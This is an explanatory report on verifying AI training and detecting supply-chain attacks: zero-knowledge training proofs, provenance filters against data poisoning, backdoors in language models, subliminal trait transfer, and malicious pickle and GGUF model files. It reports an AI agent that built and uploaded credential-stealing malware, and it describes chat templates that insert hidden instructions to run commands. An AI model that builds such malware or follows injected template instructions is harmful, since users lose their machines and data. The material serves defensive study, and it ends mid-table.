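A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data or weights it used, and without anyone repeating the calculation. The trainer first publishes *commitments*, short values that fix the weights and data without disclosing them. The trainer's software then expresses every operation in the training step as equations between whole numbers and produces a proof that the hidden values satisfy them all. The verifier needs only the proof and the commitments to check the calculation.

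A method called *sumcheck* lets the verifier avoid redoing the arithmetic. Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, which consists of very long sums. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In each round the prover must answer a random challenge, and a prover who started with a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. Functions such as exponentials are hard to express as equations, so the prover instead shows that each input and its output appear as a pair in an agreed table.

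This kind of proof covers every step, whereas proof-of-training-data relies on samples. In the scheme from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails, except with negligible probability, if someone replaces an approved example with an unapproved one or skips an update.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkDL* (2023) proved complete updates to a network with 10 million weights in under a second each. Other designs are much slower. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image classifier.

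*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved fine-tuning steps for two models with 13 billion weights, the largest so far. None of the training systems reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) goes beyond that size. But these were LoRA steps, which leave the base model unchanged. For OPT-13B, proving one update on a single example took 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

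Xia and colleagues report that proving an update takes about a thousand times as long as the update itself. Proving 10,000 updates at 249 seconds each would occupy the GPU for 29 days, even without the commitments. Proving is slow partly because GPUs are designed for quick, low-precision arithmetic, while many of these proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long, and partly because the proof has to cover every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, one LoRA update uses about 2.9 TB of memory in total, which fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point values first, so their proofs apply to that version of the calculation, not to an ordinary floating-point run.

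Liang and colleagues avoid this work by proving the finished model's test score instead of its training steps. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves what score those weights achieve on it. Because the auditor chooses the text afterwards, the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. The work of proving no longer depends on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens of text, the estimated proving time was 131 seconds, based on timing the main operations separately rather than running one complete proof.

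Despite its name, this "proof of training" gives information about the model's condition. It shows how well the committed model performs but not which data produced it. A backdoored model could pass, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests.

A proof that covers every training step ties the model to the data the trainer committed to, but, like an attestation, it does not show that the data had not been poisoned.

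## Finding poisoned training data by its source

A record of where each example came from can help reveal poison that was already in the data, which digests, attestations and proofs do not reveal. The record helps because an attacker usually controls only some of the sources. When the poison comes from a few accounts or devices, a defender can look for bad sources instead of bad examples.

### Testing one source at a time

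*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a filter. One of its examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist language from Twitter users. Those users could write whatever they liked but could not change which account a post came from. The filter relies on a *provenance feature*, such as an account, a device or a firmware version. It assumes that attackers cannot forge the feature and that they control only some of the accounts or devices.

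In the simpler version, the defender already has some examples known to be clean and proceeds as follows:

1. Group the untrusted examples by the provenance feature, for instance by device.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the same data without the first device's examples.
3. Test both models on the trusted examples. If the model trained without the device is more accurate, discard everything from that device.
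4. Do the same for each remaining device, using whatever data is left.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests single examples in a similar way. One example rarely changes a model much, so its effect is hard to tell from chance. The combined effect of all the poisoned examples from a device is clearer. Grouping examples by device also reduces the amount of training, because the number of training runs in the 2017 method grows only with the number of devices, while RONI trains at least one model per example.

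The second version is for defenders who have no trusted examples. It randomly splits each device's data into one half for training and one for evaluation. To test a device, the defender removes its data from both halves, because poisoned examples in the evaluation half would otherwise affect the result for the device they came from.

Baracaldo and colleagues show this with a small simulation. A simple model learns a boundary between two classes, and one source adds points with false labels. Some of these points shift the boundary. Others lie between the true boundary and the shifted one, so the corrupted model gives them the false label and the evaluation counts its answers as correct. The corrupted model scores 82%. If the defender removes the bad source only from the training data, the boundary moves roughly back into place, but the model now disagrees with the false labels in the evaluation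 data. Its score falls to 78%, and the bad source appears to have been useful. If the defender also removes the source from the evaluation data, the score rises from 82% to 93%, which exposes the source. The defender needs provenance records to know which evaluation points to remove.

### Results on small classifiers

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version with a trusted set on *support vector machines*, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. In their simulation, honest devices sent only clean examples and compromised devices sent only poison. They compared their method with calibrated RONI, an improved form of the older method. The table shows average accuracy for some settings. With two classes, random guessing would average 50%.

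| Examples per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Provenance method | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.14% | 50.58% | 75.36% | 90.47% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.79% | 89.04% | 83.43% | 93.06% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 83.25% | 92.47% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.82% | 90.09% | 87.99% | 92.87% |
| 70 | 70% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 59.77% | 92.56% |

The method did best where the attack had ruined the undefended model. With 50 examples per device and 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no defence. This is probably because it discards a device's data after any rise in accuracy, however small, so chance fluctuations can cause it to discard honest data. When there is little poisoned data to remove, that loss can outweigh the benefit.

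The paper is inconsistent about heavier attacks. According to its text, neither method improves accuracy once attackers control at least half of the devices. In its table, however, the provenance method is far ahead when 50% of devices are compromised and still ahead in most settings at 70%. This might be partly because the text describes runs with 100 examples per device while the table covers runs with 10, 50 and 70, but this explanation is not in the paper.

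The method also needs a lot of trusted data. In a test with 1,000 training examples, 200 of them poisoned, it did better than no defence only when the defender had at least 120 trusted examples, and detection was nearly perfect at about 280. A defender who verifies that many examples by hand has already done much of the checking.

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same group (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues), replaces the crude rule with a calibrated one. The defender first adds and removes batches of trusted data to learn how much accuracy normally changes. A device then counts as poisoned only if removing its data raises accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about one honest device in six would still exceed that threshold, so a defender with many devices would want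 a stricter one. With calibration, the method improved accuracy even when 70% of the devices were compromised.

The follow-up also shows how two compromised devices can protect each other. In another small simulation, device A shifts the decision boundary and device B adds points whose labels fit only the shifted boundary. Removing A then lowers accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A looks honest. B's points still resemble ordinary poison, so the defender can catch B first and then test A again. Rechecking every device after each discovery raises the number of training runs from roughly *k* to *k*² for *k* devices. The version without trusted data tolerates less poison and helped only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned.

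### Why the method does not carry over to large models

Some of the same researchers soon explained why the filter does not suit deep neural networks. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) object that RONI and the 2017 method both require too much retraining. They estimate that the number of training runs is on the order of the size of the dataset, which overstates it for the 2017 method, since that method retrains only once per group. But even one extra training run is expensive for a model like Olmo 3, and a web crawl has millions of sources.

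Their other objection is that both methods look for a drop in accuracy, but a backdoor causes none on test examples that lack the trigger, and the defender does not know what the trigger is. Removing the poisoned source leaves the accuracy unchanged, so neither method flags it. The filter therefore suits attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, on models small enough to retrain many times.

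### Tracing a known failure back to the training data

The search is easier once an attack has succeeded, because the defender then has an input that triggers the bad behaviour. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from one such input and traces the misclassification back to the training examples that caused it. It assumes that the defender also has the model and the complete training set, and that at most half of the training data is poisoned.

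Their tool first estimates how each training example influenced the model's final weights. It computes a gradient that shows how the last layer's weights would have to change for the model to "forget" the example and give every answer equal probability. Poisoned examples tend to have similar gradients, so the tool sorts the examples into two clusters by gradient and tests whether either cluster is benign.

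To find out, it makes the model unlearn a cluster by a short round of further training, which is much cheaper than retraining from scratch. It then compares the two models on the attack input *x* and the wrong answer *y*. The cluster is innocent if

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

*F* is the original model and *F⁻* is the model after unlearning. The loss ℓ is lower when a model's confidence in the answer *y* is higher. If confidence in the wrong answer stays the same or rises after the model unlearns a cluster, that cluster did not cause the mistake. The tool sets the cluster aside, divides the remaining examples again, and repeats this until it can set nothing more aside. It treats the examples that are left as the suspected poison.

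Shan and colleagues tested the tool on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of poisoning. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found between 96.8% and 99.9% of the poisoned examples (recall). A trace took from two minutes to about three and a half hours, with the longest on a face-recognition model trained on 2.6 million images. *Influence functions*, an established way to estimate each training example's effect on a model's answer, had precision and recall below 69% on a small image dataset. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

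The high precision depends partly on how much of the data was poisoned. In the standard backdoor test on ImageNet, 10% of about 1.28 million images were poisoned. At 99.1% precision, the tool flagged roughly 1,150 clean images, or about one in a thousand of them. If an attacker had planted only 250 images and the tool made errors at the same rate, more than four fifths of the flagged images would be clean. Shan and colleagues stress that a false positive in forensics can lead to a false accusation.

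To identify who supplied the poisoned examples, Shan and colleagues rely on logs that connect each example to a data vendor or to a server where someone could have inserted it. These logs could also help identify false positives, since wrongly flagged images would probably come from many suppliers, while real poison would come from a few. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, also recommend audit trails of who handled which data, so that a company can identify and exclude a malicious contributor after an attack.

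### Attribution in language models

*Training-data attribution* methods estimate which training examples caused a given output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several of them on language models. The researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 instruction-answer pairs (5%) by adding a trigger to the instruction and changing the sentiment of the answer. They fine-tuned models on the full set, gave them a prompt that set off the backdoor, and ranked the training examples by their estimated responsibility for the output.

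Methods based on gradients of the weights did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. The researchers' own method, RepT, uses gradients of the model's internal representations of the text and identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. A company that has kept its fine-tuning dataset and noticed its model misbehaving therefore has a reasonable chance of finding the cause.

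Tracing poison is much harder in pretraining data. Poison made up one example in twenty in that test, but 250 poisoned documents could be fewer than one in a million in a full pretraining set. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the ability to answer "which sources influenced which model behavior" as an open research gap. Attribution also has to start from a known bad output, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has noticed.

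### Datasets that change after their makers index them

Source records can address a weakness in some datasets before training begins. Many large image datasets list web addresses and captions instead of storing the images, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever controls an address when the user visits decides what the user receives.

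Domain names are leased, so if an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve different images under the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning* because the dataset's maker and its users see different content at the same address. They estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, at least 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

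To see whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought some expired domains and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of attempts, the model gave an image they had chosen the wrong label they intended.

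The maker of the list can close this gap by recording the SHA-256 digest of every image when building the list. The download program then discards any image that does not match its digest. This stops every substitution made after indexing, provided the list itself is genuine. One LAION release included digests, but they covered the text of the address and caption rather than the image, so an attacker could still have changed the image.

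The check also throws away a great deal of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of a 3.3-million-image collection with what the same addresses returned in 2023:

| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the original collection | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still matching the original digest | 1.1 million |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million |

A user who insisted on exact digest matches would have kept only a third of the original collection. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which changes the digest, so a mismatch is very weak evidence of an attack. The researchers searched this collection for domains with changed images and new owners. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that was suspicious, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

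*Perceptual hashes*, which give similar values for images that look alike, would keep more of the data. Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Six of the affected datasets now publish digests of their images, and the researchers added an optional digest check to the most popular download program. Published digests may still go unchecked. Two older face datasets already had them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them.

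Digests do not help when data is already poisoned at collection. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but many language models train on regular snapshots, which keep each page as it was when the snapshot program reached it. An attacker who can predict that moment can get a short-lived edit saved in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles if nothing else had stopped them. They suggest visiting the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot to allow time for trusted editors' corrections. By their figures, editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

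General web crawls have no earlier clean copy to compare with and no editors who review changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting content only if it appears on many unrelated sites, so that an attacker would have to compromise many of them. A site's name can be weak evidence of where its text came from. In the attack studied by Graf and colleagues, the poison is in comments on other people's pages, so the page's address identifies an honest publisher. To group the text by its real source, a crawler would have to record who wrote each comment, and commenters can open new accounts.

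### Filters that examine the content

A defender without useful source records has to examine the examples themselves. The best-known method is *activation clustering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which needs no trusted data. It relies on the model giving poisoned and clean examples the same label based on different features. In one of their tests, the attacker had added pictures of stop signs with a sticky note to a set of road-sign pictures and labelled them as speed limits. The trained network classifies a real speed-limit sign by that sign's own features, but it classifies the altered stop sign as a speed limit because it detects a stop sign with a note on it.

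These reasons show up in the network's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes for each input. The defender trains the network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, a program then compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. In the tests, over 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

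The program always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

- *Relative size.* Clean data tends to split into halves. If the attacker cannot have poisoned more than, say, 15% of a label, a cluster below that size is suspicious.
- *Silhouette score.* This standard measure shows how well two clusters fit the data. On the datasets they tried, a score above about 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poison.
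- *Reclassification.* The defender retrains without the cluster and has the new model label it. If the new model calls 90 of 100 supposed speed limits stop signs and only five speed limits, the cluster is almost certainly poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. All three datasets have a small set of labels, which the method needs to sort the examples. A language model's pretraining text has no labels, and the poisoned documents in it do not have to share one obvious wrong answer.

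Content filters have performed poorly in recent tests on language-model data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset and tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best missed most of them and had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.378 out of 1.

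*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) gives one reason such filters fail. Some filters remove examples that are hard for the model to learn, on the theory that poisoned examples are unusual. The attack in this study trained a chat model to refuse certain requests. Chat models can already refuse requests, so the researchers suggest that the poisoned examples were easy to learn and did not stand out.

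Content filtering works better when the defender knows what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from a pretraining set, using a list of keywords to pick out candidates and a small language model to examine only those. The filtering took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training. Filtering an entire pretraining set is therefore practical, but a defender looking for tampering has no keywords for a trigger that an attacker invented. Graf and colleagues found that the quality filters in their pipeline treated planted comments much like ordinary ones. They also found that having a model rewrite the text, as some makers do to produce extra training data, removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

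### Subliminal learning

The poisoned examples so far contained something wrong, such as a false label, a trigger or a planted claim. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which the training data looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it loves cats, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

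When a teacher model obsessed with cats writes a list of numbers, a content filter has nothing to find in it. Only a provenance record can show that this model wrote the list. The numbers might look just as harmless if the teacher had a more dangerous trait.

The effect does not occur with every pair of models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), it is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must start from the same initial weights, because otherwise the student's network would not connect the same odd patterns to the same trait. That seems too strict, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects*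 cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

Training details also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check that explanation for the GPT models. In experiments with a small open model, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer was generally stronger when the teacher or the student came from later in pretraining.

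The strength of the effect also varies with the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, but students of an owl-loving teacher named owls in only 9%. A subtler change was more widespread, appearing in 53 of the 56 students trained on numbers alone. These students came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the subject, so a student can pick up a subject without the teacher's opinion of it.

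*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations. When the researchers suppressed that direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, students picked up almost nothing. The trait still passed on when they removed the instruction and added the direction artificially. The trait therefore depends on the teacher's state during generation, which the weights alone do not determine. A record has to include the teacher's instructions as well as the digest of its weights, because the weights are the same with or without an instruction to love cats.

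A defender who cannot get such a record can still disrupt the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. Using a teacher from a different model family should also reduce the risk, though work by Draganov and colleagues suggests that some risk can remain.

Even a complete record of who wrote each example can miss one form of the attack. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a technique called Logit-Linear Selection, in which the biased teacher scores existing examples instead of writing new ones, and the attacker keeps those that best agree with it. Every example may then have an honest author and a correct digest. Only a record of how the attacker chose the examples would show that a biased model was involved.

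## Inspecting model files for hidden code and altered templates

Poisoned training data affects a system only through what the model learns from it. An attacker who controls a model file can act more directly, because some formats run code as soon as a program loads them, and others carry small programs that rewrite every prompt. People and software can read most of this code, so an examiner is more likely to find tampering in it than a backdoor in the weights.

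### Pickle files

*Pickle* is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, saves models in this format. A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file.

Most of the instructions do routine work, such as creating a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out three kinds that matter for security. An *import* fetches a function or other object from the Python software on the user's machine. An *invocation* runs a fetched function with values from the file. An *alteration* changes an existing object, possibly one outside the model. A harmless file might import the function that assembles a tensor and run it with the right dimensions. A malicious file can instead import a function that passes commands to the operating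 system, so the attacker's command runs before the user has given the model any input.

Pickle remains common although safer formats exist. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

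### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

A *safetensors* file holds a table of the tensors' names, types, shapes and positions, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions, so loading it cannot run an attacker's code, as loading a pickle file can. The loader also rejects any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly, so a file with a program appended to the end will not load. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, contrasts this with GGUF, the format of the quantised Olmo copies, because programs that read GGUF files ignore any extra bytes.

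Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. The release also includes settings, a chat template and sometimes Python scripts, and an attacker can alter any of them. The weights can also hide data. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored malware in the low-order bits of a model's weights. Such malware does nothing until another program extracts it, but a check of the file's structure would not find it. Safetensors also does not detect or remove backdoors that a model learned in training.

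GGUF has no pickle-style instructions either. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a GGUF file as having a header, a metadata section and the weights. The metadata includes the chat template, so anyone who repackages a model can change its template with ordinary file-editing tools.

### Configuration files that lead to code

Some models have a design that Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, does not include. Their makers supply extra Python files, and an entry in the settings file, config.json, specifies which ones Transformers should use. Using these files means running a stranger's code, so Transformers is supposed to run them only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

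On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog reported an account that exploited this feature. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the account published a supposedly fine-tuned Llama model whose settings pointed to Python files that stole credentials. The attacker also put the same code into two pickle files and wrote a chat template meant to break out of the software that processes it. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its own keys.

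Default settings in current software would have blocked all three routes. A user has to turn on `trust_remote_code`. PyTorch 2.6 and later do not load pickle files that import anything outside an approved list, and Transformers processes templates in a restricted environment. But ThreatRoundup warns that some servers process templates without that restriction.

Five hours later, the same account returned under a new name with a repository that contained no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning, and a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. A missing weight file is a reason to look closer, though some legitimate repositories also lack weights, such as those that share only a tokenizer. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from real victims.

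Leaving `trust_remote_code` off did not always prevent a model from running hidden code. In May 2026, a flaw in Transformers entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-4372. MITRE's official record, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) explains that an attacker could name a second repository in an internal field of config.json. When a user loaded the model in the standard way, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with all the user's privileges.

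Pluto Security, a security firm, disclosed the details on 4 June. VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* reports the firm's finding that the attack worked even with `trust_remote_code` set to false. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-4372*, from Croatia's computer-emergency team, attributes the flaw to Transformers accepting internal settings from a file without filtering them and running the downloaded code without isolation. The advisories call the flaw critical, but OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) scores it 7.8 out of 10, or "high". The score takes into account that a user has to load the malicious model.

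As with the Diffusers flaws, the code that ran was outside the files a careful user would have checked. A scan of the first repository could find the suspicious field in config.json, but the attacker could change the code in the second repository at any time.

### How scanners read pickle files

A scanner can list a pickle file's imports without running the file. The simplest scanners, such as ModelScan, raise an alarm if any import is on a *denylist* of dangerous functions, so they miss any dangerous function left off the list. Fickling flags every import that is not on an *allowlist* of functions known to be safe, which causes false alarms on harmless models with unusual parts. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches.

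Qin and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Their harmless files were 685 pickle-based files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and 21 that it had labelled unsafe. They also made malicious files to test particular weaknesses. The table shows the share of all test files that each scanner could process and the share of harmless files it wrongly flagged, among those it could process:

| Scanner | Type of list | Files it could scan | False-positive rate |
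|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

ModelScan's low false-positive rate is less impressive because it could not scan three files in ten. An organisation that treated those files as clean would be trusting files that had not been scanned. Fickling flagged nearly every file, so its alarms were almost useless for telling malicious files from safe ones.

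The study counts all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless, but they came from popular repositories. Malicious repositories often disappear before they become popular, so Hugging Face's "unsafe" label may still be right for files elsewhere. Hugging Face also gave the milder label "caution" to 2,998 of the 8,859 files it had scanned in these popular repositories. Users who see warnings on a third of files will probably learn to ignore them.

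Some malicious files also escape scanning. PyTorch and similar libraries can find a pickle inside several kinds of archive, and a scanner that does not open the same archives misses it. Qin and colleagues made test files of this kind, and none of the three scanners could process any of them.

The paper also reports a weakness in its finding. A pickle file can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can first change the table so that a harmless-looking number leads to a dangerous function. ModelScan missed every test file that did this, and Fickling could not process them. PickleScan flagged them all, perhaps for importing the table itself.

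DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, simulates the loading process step by step without running any dangerous function, so it can follow such changes. It then evaluates how the file uses each import, because legitimate models sometimes need functions that look dangerous. Some YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use a general-purpose Python function to rebuild part of their network, and an attacker could use the same function to reach harmful code.

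DITTO scanned every file in a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, missed none of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. It did much better than the other scanners, but the same researchers designed DITTO and assembled the collection, which included the attack they had discovered. Nobody has yet reported how DITTO performs against attackers who know how it works.

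A *restricted loader* checks a file against an allowlist while loading it and stops if it finds anything not on the list. This makes it safer than a scanner whose warnings a user can overlook, but it blocks some harmless models. In work that Qin and colleagues cite, a restricted loader called PickleBall blocked 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. A user who turns off the restriction to load a blocked model loses the loader's protection.

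### Hub labels that depend on the file name

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners by uploading files with known attacks, including the same malicious pickle under several names. PickleScan flagged the pickle when its name ended in .pkl or .pt, but reported "not a pickle" when it ended in .json or .keras.

Hugging Face labeled two malicious files in the skops format "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. It should have labeled them "not scanned". The study also found false alarms. Models for Keras, another machine-learning library, can include *Lambda layers*, which hold a custom function. Hugging Face marked harmless models with these layers "Unsafe" because it displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners.

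Even a correct label may not stop people from downloading an unsafe model. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but that anyone could still download in May 2026. Ali loaded two of its pickle files in a controlled environment and recorded them running system commands, collecting information about the machine and contacting outside servers.

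Running a file in isolation gives strong evidence if the file misbehaves, but weaker evidence if nothing happens, because malicious code can wait for a particular date or check whether it is inside a test machine. The examiner also needs real isolation. Qin and colleagues excluded the tool ModelTracer from their comparison because it loads the suspect file before analysing it, which makes it unsafe to run on an ordinary computer.

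### Reading chat templates

The chat template in a GGUF file is a short program, written in Jinja2, that runs before each reply. A benign template marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. It may also contain conditional steps, such as adding a list of tools only if the user has supplied some.

A malicious template can use the same features to insert text that never appears in the chat window. Many programs that run GGUF models process templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, so a scanner that looks only for code that could escape it will find nothing. *Canary*, a project that scans GGUF templates, points out that a template can pass such a test and still rewrite what the model reads whenever the user types a particular word.

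Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* notes that anyone who reads the template can spot an added condition. If a backdoor depends on a trigger phrase, the phrase usually appears in the template's text, whereas someone examining the weights has to guess it.

A program can reduce how much people have to read by comparing each template with the original maker's. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* applied this approach to the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026, looking for departures from common or inherited templates. Pillar Security counted only about 2,600 models with distinct templates among more than 180,000 quantised models that month, few enough for a small team to read. A difference doesn't prove tampering. The volunteer who adjusted the tool handling in the Olmo template had an honest reason, and someone has to read a change to learn the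 reason for it.

The examiner must also read the template in the downloaded file, because Pillar Security (2025) found that an attacker could make a repository's page display a clean template while the file contained a malicious one. Pillar reported this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. By Pillar's account, neither company treated it as a vulnerability in its platform, and both left users to vet the models they download.

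### Bytes after the last tensor

Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that the header and tensor table describe, so an attacker can add data at the end without changing how the model behaves. A scanner can detect this by calculating where the last tensor should end and comparing that position with the length of the file. If the table of a quantised Olmo copy puts the end at byte 4,470,000,000 but the file is 4,481,470,000 bytes long, the extra 11.47 million bytes do not belong to the model.

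This check is quick because it needs the header, the tensor table and the file's length but none of the weights. It also works when the hidden data is compressed or encrypted, because it does not depend on recognising the data. Compression can remove the patterns that a scanner for known malware searches for.

### The scan of 3,273,389 repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, about one per 650,000 repositories. By 27 November, people had downloaded them 2,428 times.

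An account called Mir2k had published two of the five. After the last tensor, each file contained a Windows *remote access trojan*, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. The trojan could not start by itself. The templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November, but Mir2k replaced both on 26 November. The new templates included an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command. If the user copied that command into a Windows command window, it would extract and start the trojan.

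The other three models, identical copies from an account called timdedid, had no hidden program. When a common phrase such as "What is" appeared, their template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script. This could harm only users who had connected the model to an AI agent with permission to run commands.

The title of Düzgün's post refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but Düzgün explains in the post that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is probably much smaller, because copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November had the trojan but nothing to start it, and later users had to run the command themselves.

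The report is one researcher's work, and Düzgün also wrote gguf-radar, the free scanner that the post recommends. The best confirmation is that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also gives a later count of 2,807 downloads from an "independent check", without saying who made it. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01, gives the same figure but names Düzgün's project as the source. Neither article includes a separate analysis of the trojan.

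The two articles also differ on whether the files were clean at first. HK01 describes them as completely clean, but Düzgün found that the trojan was there from the start and only the template changed. If Düzgün is right, a check for extra bytes would have exposed the Mir2k files on the day they appeared.

The scan could find only the kinds of tampering it looked for, so its count of five malicious models on Hugging Face is unreliable. *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, with no false positives. These figures deserve less weight because they are self-reported on an unsigned page. The counts may also differ because the two projects scanned at different times or used different criteria to separate malicious templates from odd ones.

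### Checking every version

The Mir2k models show how a check can give different answers for two versions of one model. The table sets out what each method would probably have found, given Düzgün's description of the files:

| Check | As first uploaded | After 26 November |
|---|---|---|
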